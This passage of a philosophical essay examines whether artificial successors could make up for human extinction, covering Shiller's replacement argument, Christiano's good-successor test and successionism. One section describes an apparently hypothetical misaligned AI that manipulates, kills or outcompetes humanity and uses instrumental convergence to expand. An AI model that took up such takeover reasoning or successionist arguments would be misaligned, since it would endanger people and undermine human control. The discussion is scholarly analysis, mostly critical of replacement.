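Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with a view most people accept, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. As in Singer's example of fossil fuels, the choice affects who will exist. If one policy leads to a population in 2300 with a well-being of 60 each, and another leads to different people with a well-being of 80 each, the first policy does not lower anyone from 80 to 60. If the first policy is wrong, it must be because the second outcome is better, which is equally a reason to aim for that outcome. He adds that most large policies do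 both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we could hardly approve any of them.

This shows that we have some reason to benefit future generations, but not that we should give up having descendants to do so. Shiller gets closer to his conclusion by extending the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life. Shiller says we should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life. He thinks the case for replacing the whole species is even stronger, because every later generation would benefit too.

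He rules out forcing replacement on anyone, and he asks nobody to commit suicide. Each generation could have fewer biological children and make more artificial ones, who would keep the last humans company. He also does not call replacement a duty. He accepts that people might have every right to go on having children, and claims only that letting artificial minds replace humanity would be good and decent.

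McMahan's objection to replacing people does not apply under these limits, because nobody dies to make room for anyone else. The limits do not protect other animals, though, and Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much. Rolston would be appalled, but this is a natural conclusion for anyone who counts only well-being.

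### Imperfection, enhancement and variety

Shiller considers the objection that struggle and failure give human lives some of their depth. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But he replies that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. It would also be an amazing coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. If some imperfection is good for a creature, its designers can include it.

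Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller thinks starting again would be easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair. That prediction could be wrong, but his other reply is stronger. Even a perfected human being would need food and a good deal of space, while artificial creatures could be more efficient, so the same resources could support many more of them.

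A third objection is that humans add to the world's variety, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that people have destroyed much of the variety in nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that if variety requires humans, we could keep a token number of them in small communities.

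### Whether the argument requires extinction

That last concession makes it much harder to argue for extinction. Suppose the Earth could support artificial lives worth 1,000 units of well-being. Keeping eight million people, a thousandth of today's population, might reduce that total by one unit, while the people themselves might add back 0.1 units. Letting them die out would therefore gain only 0.9 units. Anyone who values the survival of *Homo sapiens* at more than 0.9 units should want to keep them.

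Shiller could appeal to his point about fairness and say that it would be wrong to keep creating humans when better lives were possible. But then he could not offer the token population as an answer to people who value variety. And if the humans in these communities have good lives and want children, it is hard to see whom they would be treating unfairly.

The ban on force causes a similar difficulty. Suppose 99 people in 100 stop having children, while the remaining 80 million have three children per couple and bring them up to do the same. The population would return to eight billion in roughly 350 years. Without force, extinction requires practically everyone to agree to stop having children, and to keep agreeing for generations.

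Shiller's argument still supports giving most resources to artificial minds, if they would live better than people. But Shiller was writing about the resources of one planet, and the conflict between people and machines almost disappears if the machines can leave it. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that could use the rest, and then the light of other stars, would give up very little by letting people keep the whole planet.

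There is also no hurry to replace humanity. If the future could last a billion years, spending another thousand years finding out whether artificial minds are conscious would take up a millionth of it. Human extinction would be permanent, and if the artificial minds were not conscious, nobody would ever be happy again.

Shiller says that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, a demonstration that some premise must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. He thinks it quite reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created an artificial mind. But he warns that this doubt leaves the moral question unanswered, because we might learn more about minds later. A person who would still object to replacement by creatures known to be happy must dispute the argument's values, not only its claims about technology.

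### Artificial heirs as insurance

In 2024 Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a weaker proposal. They regard human extinction as a tragedy, and want people to prepare artificial successors in case it happens anyway, for example through runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic. Such successors would be a clear example of a counterfactual replacement.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the plan accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on avoiding the catastrophe. But he also thinks it could be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case, so this objection depends on how much money and effort the preparations would take.

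Erler finds the insurance least reliable against AI itself. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might compete with the heirs for the computers they were supposed to run on. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of friendly successors might already exist and be able to resist it. Erler replies that a network strong enough to protect itself should also be strong enough to protect people, which would make the insurance unnecessary.

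Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the AI that killed everyone might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely in the usual scenarios, in which people build a powerful tool that pursues its goal in a way they didn't foresee, such as giving everybody cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Nobody would have designed such a tool to have a worthwhile life of its own.

### What a future without consciousness is worth

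Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that their artificial heirs might not be conscious, a possibility Erler takes seriously. Some philosophers think that a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects her earlier and later selves. If unconscious machines can have memories and beliefs, people might survive as those machines. And if knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for us even when we feel nothing, surviving in this way might be good for us.

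Erler does not find these assumptions persuasive. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did. The sleepwalker might become a superb pianist or finish a great novel, but nobody would consciously hear the music or read the book. Erler then imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess far better than any person. Each program makes unprecedented advances in its own field, but no conscious observer exists. He doubts that such a world would contain much of value.

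For a classical utilitarian, a successor civilisation without any conscious beings has a relative value of exactly 0. But some of Parfit's readers care more about the highest achievements in science and art than about happiness, and they could think a proof of a great theorem was worth something even if no conscious being ever understood it.

So a great deal depends on whether machines can be conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for it. What a machine says about itself is poor evidence. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings, so they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel any. Looking inside the machine helps only if we know what to look for, and the main theories disagree:

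- **Global workspace theory** holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its contents available to many other processes at once. A computer could probably be built to do the same.
- **Integrated information theory** holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. An ordinary digital computer might then have almost none, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.
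- **Biological theories** hold that consciousness depends on being alive, perhaps on the way a body regulates itself. No present-day computer would qualify, however intelligent its behaviour.

Choosing such successors would therefore be another gamble, because their value relative to humanity's is unknown, and if the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

If machines can be conscious, they also pose a problem before any replacement happens. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to keep such systems from threatening humanity without mistreating them. The systems that would be most valuable as successors are also the ones whose interests would matter morally while people controlled them.

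### When a machine kills everyone

Shiller, Lavazza and Vilaça discuss successors that people choose. A misaligned AI, one that does not try to do what people want, might instead replace them without their consent. Torres doubts this is likely, but considers what the main positions on extinction imply about several versions of it.

In one version, a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. If the arguments are good and nobody is coerced, mainly further-loss theorists would object.

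In a more violent version, the AI kills people with drones and engineered diseases, and destroys the systems that supply food and money. Nearly everyone in all three camps would condemn the killing. The philosopher David Benatar wants humanity to end, but only by people no longer having children. One of the few exceptions is a group called the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for using engineered diseases to kill everyone.

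The AI might also kill everybody instantly and painlessly. Equivalence theorists disagree about this case. Some follow Epicurus, who thought that death cannot harm the person who dies, because by then there is nobody left to harm. Others think that a painless death still takes away the years a person would have had. The second view is much easier to believe about ordinary murder, since killing someone in their sleep is still wrong.

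These judgments about killing do not depend on what the machine does afterwards, because no successor can give the dead their lost years. If the machine does not understand moral reasons, perhaps it cannot act wrongly, but people who knowingly released it could have acted wrongly.

The total view gives humanity less protection. If humanity's future would contain 100 million billion lives, a successor whose future was one part in a million better would add as much value as 100 billion lives, over twelve times the number of people now alive. Someone who cared only about the total would have to accept killing everyone if there was no other way to get that successor. In practice there almost certainly would be another way, because a machine able to settle other stars would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. People who accept moral constraints against killing can reject the murder of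 eight billion people without this calculation.

### How a machine could shut out other successors

If a pandemic killed everyone, another species might evolve on Earth, and aliens might eventually settle the space people had left empty. An AI that killed everyone could prevent both.

Torres explains this concern with the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably be better able to achieve it if it stays in existence, becomes more intelligent and acquires more resources. It could therefore keep expanding even if that goal was as pointless as making paperclips.

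If such a machine covered the Earth's land with mines and power stations, apes that might have evolved to take humanity's place would have nowhere to live, even if it never hunted them. If it spared the forests, it might still act against any animals that began to build machines of their own, because they could one day become rivals. In space, it could settle planets long before aliens arrived and then refuse to give them up.

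An artificial successor might not expand or last. It could break down after a few centuries, or reach its goal and stop. It could also leave for richer sources of metal and energy and abandon the Earth to its remaining animals. But if it does expand and last, it will have taken the place of every other successor, so how much of the loss is made up for will depend on its own worth.

Suppose humanity's future is worth 1,000 units. Suppose also that if people vanish and nobody else interferes, aliens will use 84 per cent of the resources, which is Riché's best guess, and do as much good with them as people would. The table compares a machine that breaks down soon after killing everyone with machines that take all the resources. It leaves out the harm of the killing.

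| What the machine does afterwards | Machine's relative value | Loss from humanity's being extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks down, and aliens come later | Does not matter | 160 |
| Takes everything and creates nothing of value | 0 | 1,000 |
| Takes everything and does a quarter as well as people | 0.25 | 750 |
| Takes everything and does as well as people | 1 | 0 |
| Takes everything and causes great suffering | −0.5 | 1,500 |

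In this example, a machine that expands is better than one that breaks down only if it does at least 84 per cent as well as people would. If aliens would have used only 30 per cent of the space, the bottom of Finnveden's range, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

The loss could be even larger. A machine might spread faster than people would have, or take space by force, and so reach planets that aliens would have settled even if humanity had survived. If the aliens would have produced 300 units of value there, a machine that produces nothing of value brings the total loss to 1,300. The earlier formula does not include those 300 units because it covers only the resources that people would have used.

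The negative figure in the table could also arise without any cruelty. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and an AI might give its worker machines something similar if that made them work better. An AI that did not care about suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method.

### Christiano on good successors

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when we should be happy for an unaligned AI to flourish. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

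A good successor can be compared with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of producing an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. If extinction left the universe empty and worthless, the successor would have to be worth at least 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI to match the gamble. The threshold is higher if others might follow us. If aliens recovered 84 per cent of the value after extinction, the gamble would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.84, or about 98 per cent as much as an aligned AI, and the successor would have to be worth at least that much.

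Christiano distinguished between an AI whose own welfare matters and an AI that wants good things to happen. Suppose a single conscious machine happily fills a galaxy with paperclips. Its happiness counts for something, but the galaxy contains almost nothing else of value. Now suppose an unconscious machine fills a galaxy with happy, conscious beings. The machine has no welfare, but the future it creates could be very good. The consciousness of the AI that first takes control may therefore matter much less than that of the minds it goes on to create.

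Christiano thought people often confused whether an AI deserves good treatment with whether it would use the universe well. Someone who rightly wants to treat a conscious AI well may come to approve of whatever it does with the universe. Companies could make this confusion worse by designing machines to seem lovable. Optimists about AI tend to compare it to our children, but Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare it to a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space in pursuit of something like profit.

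In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett suspects that pessimists also have a misleading picture of unaligned machines. They tend to imagine a paperclip maker, or a machine with more or less random desires. He questions whether unaligned machines are less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. His doubt is reasonable, since a machine's inner workings might make it conscious whether or not it obeys us, but it does less to answer Christiano's concern about what the machine would want.

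Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, which was deliberately far-fetched, people simulate a planet on which life evolves, wait until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show that civilisation the real world and hand over control. Its members would have evolved much as we did, so their values might be about as good as a typical alien civilisation's. If every civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, each would lose its own planet and gain another.

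Selfish civilisations could undermine the exchange by keeping their own planet and accepting someone else's. Christiano suggested that the simulators could first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer. He added that we might be the ones being tested, which gives even selfish people some reason to be generous. Nobody could carry out such a plan today, and Christiano himself called it completely insane. But it does show that unaligned minds need not be worthless, because the simulated people would not be trying to do what we wanted.

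When pressed for a number, he guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned one. He thought more reflection might reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent. Two people who later argued about this online found that their own guesses were close, at 10 to 30 per cent and 15 per cent, though none of these numbers comes from a measurement or a model.

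Christiano still strongly preferred an aligned AI to an unaligned one, even if the unaligned one would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could think for longer before deciding whether to hand over control, which they could not take back afterward.

### Recent arguments about succession

The idea that AI should replace humanity is now often called successionism. Its best-known supporter in the technology industry may be Larry Page, a Google co-founder. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, at a party in 2015 Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. An October 2025 essay in the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, described such views as "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. The people it discussed included Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award, the highest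 prize in computer science, that March.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports on a gathering of successionists attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The organisers let the reporter quote only the keynote speakers by name. Attendance does not show that these employees or their companies want AI to replace people.

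Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of successionists, told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Futurism reports that he said successionists see a preference for people over AI as a kind of "mind virus".

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a more moderate proposal in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, recommending that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and change their values in response. This need not involve anyone's extinction. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values today may be mistaken, so keeping people in control could make those mistakes permanent. But this reasoning requires some confidence that reflection would improve the AIs' values, and people would have to judge that before giving up control.

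Opponents of replacement often reject the demand that humanity justify its existence by being the best. *Alignment and succession* argues that people may keep their own part of the universe even if someone "proved" that other beings would use it better. A reader asked why AIs should not claim all of space on the same grounds. One answer is that a claim to a home you already live in is stronger than a claim to empty galaxies. That would protect people on Earth but not settle who should have the rest of space, where most of the future may lie.

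*Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation grows out of the last and approves of the next. It rejects a case in which llamas farmed by chimpanzees become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. Shiller's plan falls between the two. Each generation would approve of its artificial children, but the children would be designed and would not come from their parents' bodies. Whether they had grown out of humanity or merely replaced it would depend on how much they inherited in other ways, such as through language and upbringing.

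Other critics focus on why the idea spreads. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who find the risks of AI painful to think about will be drawn to a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Shiller makes the opposite accusation, that attachment to our own species biases us against replacement. The first claim may well be true, but neither shows whether successionists are right.

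The idea could be dangerous whether or not it is true. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which people want to destroy humanity for reasons that include giving AI a "fresh start". Shiller rules out force, but someone could accept his conclusion and ignore his limits.

Most of the public argument about AI and extinction is about how dangerous AI is, rather than whether it would matter if AI replaced us. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how quickly AI would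 advance and whether people could recover from mistakes. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of AI researchers, and they often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them.

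## Values that no successor could supply

Suppose humanity's successors lived as happily as people would have, in the same numbers and for just as long. On the total view, the replacement would make the world no worse. Many people would still regret it, and several philosophers have tried to explain why that regret might be justified.

Philosophers who think human extinction would matter even if another species replaced us give very different reasons. Some think humanity is valuable in itself. Others appeal to the hopes of people already alive, to work humanity has begun, or to loyalty. A successor that read our books and continued our science would satisfy some of these concerns but not others.

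### Preserving humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is to increase the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, as great works of art and natural wonders may, and that we should respond to such value by sustaining whatever has it.

Someone who loves Venice wants Venice to survive. She doesn't want as many Venices as possible, and a finer city in another lagoon would not console her if Venice sank. If humanity is valuable in this way, its successors could be just as valuable without making up for its loss.

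Some people think that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. They may find it hard to say what would be bad about a peaceful extinction in which everyone chose to have no children. On Frick's account, they can say that humanity needs new people to survive, as an orchestra needs new players, even if a bigger orchestra would be no better.

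But if humanity is valuable for its reason, art and love, successors with the same qualities should have the same final value. It then seems arbitrary to mourn one species when an equally valuable one has taken its place.

Handfield's *A good exit* explains a reply from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen that applies to valuable things in general. Cohen distinguished between conserving a valuable thing and conserving the value in it. Suppose a library could exchange its only medieval manuscript for one that scholars rate slightly higher. Anyone who cares only about the amount of value should agree to the exchange. Cohen thought there was some reason to refuse, either because the first manuscript already exists or because it is the library's own.

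Cohen's conservatism does not imply that humans are better than their successors. If the strangers were already here and humans were the proposed replacement, it would favour keeping the strangers. On this view, a valuable thing also has the same claim to be kept whether it is ten years old or ten thousand.

A critic could object that this reason would have us reject a replacement that was far better. Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh it, so he could agree to such a replacement and still think that something was lost. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Cohen with Frick and contrasts them with philosophers who want to prevent extinction for the sake of additional lives.

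### Why people want others to come after them

Mogensen also observes that even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Why should that matter so much?

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living to a normal old age, but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. He asks whether a cancer researcher would keep looking for a cure that might take fifty years, or a novelist would finish her book, and he expects many activities to seem less worthwhile. He also considers a world like that of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where people lose heart because nobody can have children, even though no one dies early as a result.

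In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We keep caring about our work even though we know we will die, but we might stop if we thought no people would live after us. A successor species that never got cancer and could not read would be little comfort to a cancer researcher or a novelist.

Scheffler's argument seems to imply that nothing we do matters, since humanity must end sooner or later. If each generation's activities matter only because a later generation's do, the last generation's activities have no value, and so neither do those of any generation before it. The philosopher Mark Johnston asked whether life would then be a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays each investor with the next one's money. Handfield avoids this problem by assuming that our projects need to continue only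 for a substantial but limited time. The researcher, for example, needs there to be patients in the next few centuries, but not in a billion years. This assumption answers the objection, but it also means that Scheffler's argument gives us little reason to care about the distant human future.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) goes further and argues that the timing of humanity's end doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view. He agrees that people reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work, and he compares the last generation's disappointment to that of a couple who hoped for children but cannot have any. But he argues that some generation must be the last, so delaying extinction only passes the disappointment to other people.

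Lenman also doesn't think humanity could die too young, because a species has no proper lifespan against which to measure its age. If humanity disappears tomorrow, alien observers might say it died in old age, but if it lasts for many more millennia, today will seem part of its childhood.

This is a good argument against treating humanity's early end like the death of a child. It doesn't show that timing is irrelevant, because a longer history could contain more happy lives or greater discoveries. Handfield adds that a delay benefits the people who would otherwise have been last. The new last generation is not worse off, since its members would never have existed without the delay. So each generation has a reason to postpone the end.

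Handfield thinks the most important reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its final generations. He describes a generation's well-being with a simple model:

*w* = *p* + *s*

Here *p* is the value of what the generation itself produces and enjoys, and *s* is what it gains when later generations continue its projects. *s* can be negative, for instance if our descendants destroy the art we left them or commit terrible injustices.

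Handfield writes in a footnote that these later generations need not be *Homo sapiens*, but their culture must have some continuity with ours. If an unrelated alien species on a distant planet achieved what we had hoped our descendants would, it would add nothing to our well-being. He suggests that a more elaborate model could let *s* vary with the strength of this cultural continuity.

Suppose *p* is 60, and *s* is 40 if human descendants carry on everything the last generation cared about. That generation's well-being is then 100 with human descendants, 60 with strangers who know nothing about humans, and 80 with machines that carry on half of what it cared about. The machines therefore make up for half of the well-being lost by not having human descendants.

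Handfield also foresees a tragic conflict. As the stars burn out, conditions will eventually become so bad that any new people would have wretched lives, yet the last generation will still want someone to continue its work. He thinks that generation might have to choose extinction for the sake of those who would otherwise be born. Successors who shared our culture and could live comfortably in the cold might spare it that choice.

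### Projects that humanity has begun

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because humanity has unfinished long-term projects. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this remark into an argument.

Knutzen distinguishes between the value of continuing an activity and the value of making progress towards a goal. He assumes that art has no overall goal, so we can continue it but not complete it. Science has a goal, which is to understand nature systematically. If humanity died out now, it would leave that goal unmet.

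A just world is also a goal, but Knutzen doesn't think it gives us a reason to keep humanity going. If there are people, we should make sure they have enough to eat, but we don't need people to exist so that we can feed them. By contrast, finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere might be a reason to continue.

Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. If the team wins, the early runners share the victory, even though they are long dead. He says this would make humanity's future more meaningful, which is different from making it happier. Physicists might one day discover a single theory of all the forces without improving anyone's life, and he would still think the discovery worth hoping for.

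Knutzen considers the objection that progress without welfare may be pointless. It would be pointless, for example, for people to stand in a long chain holding lights, making a pattern that would look beautiful from space, if nobody saw it and nobody enjoyed taking part. Knutzen replies that science aims at something worth having, and that scientists find meaning in contributing to it. Insisting that only welfare counts assumes what he denies. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that progress may have some value of its own, and he allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

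The relay race comparison suggests that successors continue our projects only if they build on our work. Suppose humanity has completed 60 per cent of the scientific project when it dies out. Strangers who found our libraries and started from there would be continuing our project, but if they began from nothing and finished it, our 60 per cent would have contributed nothing. Knutzen writes about future human beings, but the comparison does not require the successors to be human.

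In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that humanity's reason to survive does not depend on having already begun its projects. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future can be meaningful in the way that a life can. The philosopher Susan Wolf holds that a life gains meaning through active engagement in worthwhile projects that the person cares about. Masny argues that just as someone with no projects has a reason to find some, humanity would have a reason to survive in order to begin science if it had never done so. He adds that humanity would still have a reason to continue after science was complete, because other worthwhile projects, such as art and the protection of people's welfare, never end.

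If Masny is right, strangers who start from nothing could have a future just as meaningful as ours, and meaning would be as replaceable as happiness. A position between his and Knutzen's is that earlier work may add a reason to pursue a project without being the only reason. A writer who has spent ten years on a novel has a reason to finish it that doesn't apply to starting a different one, even if someone with no novel underway also has a reason to start.

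In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard also appeal to past effort. They argue that even if everybody agreed to bring about extinction, it would wrong our ancestors because it would make their sacrifices for posterity less worthwhile. Whether a successor could preserve the worth of those sacrifices depends on what our ancestors were trying to achieve. If machines replaced us and read our books, that might satisfy someone who died saving a library, but probably not someone who died to save her village.

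### Loyalty to our own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams defends a preference for human beings in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams rejects the idea that anything matters to the universe as a whole, but holds that humans matter more to us.

Some philosophers think we should care about properties such as rationality or the capacity to feel, whoever has them. Williams asks why those properties matter. If they matter because they matter to us, he argues, then being human matters for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better from nobody's point of view, he thinks that claim relies on the idea of cosmic importance, which these philosophers claim to have given up.

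Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed either our prejudices or humanity itself. He thinks people who care only about rationality and similar properties may have to help them. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist when a more powerful one tries to absorb it. He acknowledges that group loyalty has often gone along with lies and violence.

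The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that racists could also defend themselves by saying that their own race matters more to them. Williams had pointed out that racists usually either give no reasons for discriminating or invent false ones, whereas people openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support. Grau says that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and did not claim that this proved favouring humans innocent. Grau reads Williams correctly, but this leaves much of the objection unanswered, because a preference can be deep and openly held and still be unjust.

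Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because we would hardly care if we discovered that half the people we know were made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau replies that this shows only that people don't have biology in mind when they call someone human. They mean something looser, a kind of creature whose life they share, and this would include the silicon people.

That reply weakens loyalty as an objection to replacement. If our silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, machines that had grown up among us might be human too. Loyalty would then rule out replacement by aliens, but perhaps not by those machines.

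Williams also criticises philosophers who settle such questions by asking what an impartial observer would want. An observer who took on all the suffering in the world, he thinks, would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would experience all the happiness as well. Grau replies that no sane being could be much consoled by the happiness. He may be right about how we would feel, but people in agony often judge badly, so that feeling is weak evidence about whether the world is worth keeping.

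Even if loyalty is justified, it doesn't imply that the universe would be worse without us. A loyal person could refuse the aliens' offer while agreeing that a neutral judge would accept it. She might care about what happens after her death, as parents do, but her reason comes from her relationship to humanity. The aliens don't share that relationship, so they have no such reason to keep us.

### Whether we are the only moral agents

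Another argument is that extinction might remove the only beings that will ever be able to choose between right and wrong. Torres quotes this suggestion from Toby Ord, and it doesn't depend on attachment to humans. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas similarly thought that humans were the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for what they do, and that without them there would be no morality in the physical world.

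A successor can make up for this kind of loss completely, as long as it is a moral agent. It need not be happy or good, so a cruel species that understood what it was doing would qualify, but a paperclip maker that could not respond to moral reasons would not, however clever it was. The other moral agent also need not be a counterfactual replacement, since one in a distant galaxy would make up for the loss just as well.

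The force of the argument therefore depends on whether other moral agents exist or will ever evolve. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that no moral agents ever arise elsewhere, and a 90 per cent chance that none would evolve on Earth after us. If these are independent, our extinction has a 54 per cent chance of ending morality permanently. Given the same two estimates, the combined chance is probably higher, because if intelligence is hard to evolve, it is likely to be missing in both places.

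The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued that our cosmic significance depends on what else of value the universe contains. If we are alone, nearly everything of value may be here, and we are enormously significant. But this significance does not by itself make our extinction worse. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1,000 units. Those units are all the value in the universe if there is none elsewhere, and a thousandth of it if there are 999,000 units elsewhere. Extinction removes 1,000 units in either case. Being alone makes the loss greater only for someone who thinks it especially important that the universe contain at least some value, or at least one moral agent.

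### Four cases

The following cases show where these views differ. In the first three, people stop having children and the last of them die peacefully of old age, so these cases don't involve the harm of killing.

- **Exchange.** The next day, equally happy strangers who know nothing about humanity take over the Earth.
- **Gap.** The same strangers appear ten million years later.
- **Heirs.** Beings of another kind have grown up with our books, and they carry on our research, our music and our arguments.
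- **Gradual change.** People keep having children, but each generation differs slightly from its parents. After 300,000 years, nobody alive is human.

The table shows whether each value survives.

| What matters | Exchange | Gap | Heirs | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity's final value | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Keeping valuable things that exist | No | No | Partly | Partly |
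| Others carrying on what we value | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Unfinished projects | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loyalty to our kind | No | No | Only if the heirs count as human | Unclear |
| The existence of moral agents | Yes | Not during the gap | Yes | Yes |

All the successors in the table are assumed to be moral agents and, in the last two cases, to live as well as people would have.

On the total view, only the gap involves a loss. If people would have survived for a billion years, a gap of ten million years is 1 per cent of that time, but at 100 million births a year it means a million billion fewer lives. The gap also matters to Ord and Jonas if they care about morality being absent for a time, not only about its ending forever.

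On most of the other views, the exchange is already a loss, so the gap makes nothing worse. The length of the gap can still affect whether the strangers become heirs. If they arrived after a century, they would find libraries and laboratories and could take up Knutzen's baton, but after ten million years hardly any of our books would be left to read.

The third case separates people who value our culture from those who value human beings. Scheffler's novelist would still have readers, and Knutzen's scientists would still have successors. Handfield thinks cultural extinction should concern us more than biological extinction, if we had to distinguish them. Someone who loves humanity the way another person loves Venice would find this outcome much less satisfying, just as saving Venice's paintings would not make up for losing the city. Cohen's conservatism falls in between, because it applies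 to languages and works of art as well as to human biology.

Heirs could also enjoy the things we leave behind. Handfield imagines that a meteorite will kill everyone, but that the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive if one person suffered the equivalent of a hard kick in the shins. He doesn't think saving the paintings would justify that suffering if nobody would ever see them. If heirs would visit the gallery, saving them would seem well worth the kick.

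How bad gradual change is depends on whether we are concerned with what people lose or with what happens to humanity. Suppose each generation keeps 99.9 per cent of what its parents valued. After ten generations, about 99 per cent remains, so everyone can expect their great-grandchildren to care about much the same things. After 10,000 generations, only about one part in 22,000 of what the first generation valued remains, even though every generation had heirs who shared almost all its values.

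Whether humanity has gone too depends on what humanity is. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick raises the question of what humanity's survival means but gives no positive answer. A language can disappear through gradual change, as Latin did when it became Italian, French and Spanish. Latin has no native speakers now, but nobody ever had to be the last one to speak it to their children. Few people regret this as much as they would regret the death of a language whose last speaker had nobody to talk to. If humanity is like Latin, gradual change could be a form of terminal extinction, but one of the least regrettable.

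### How much human future these values require

One way to include such values in the earlier formula is to add a fixed amount, *K*, for whatever the successor cannot supply:

loss from being extinct = *H* × (1 − *a* × *r*) + *K*

Suppose *H* is 1,000 units and *K* is 50. If a successor takes over everything at once and does exactly as well as people would, the net loss is 50. If it does 5 per cent better, there is no net loss, and if it does 20 per cent better, there is a net gain of 150. This fits Cohen's view that other reasons can outweigh the reason to keep an existing thing.

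Someone could instead hold that no amount of welfare outweighs humanity's survival. She would reject every successor, however good, but she would also have to let billions of other beings suffer terribly if that were the only way to save the last few villages of humans. Frick's comparison with art does not support this, since we would not let many people suffer to save a painting.

It is hard to say how large *K* should be, but for these values it seems to be much smaller than the value of a vast human future. If Handfield is right, the loss falls mainly on the last generations. If it affected three generations of eight billion people each, and took away 40 per cent of the value of each life, the loss would equal 9.6 billion whole lives. That is enormous, but it is less than a ten-millionth of the 100 million billion lives that might fit into Parfit's billion years.

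Knutzen's value has an upper limit, because it gives no further reason to continue once science is complete. Some people who value achievement might even prefer an earlier end. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without its last fights, and Handfield points out that the same reasoning could apply to a civilisation in decline.

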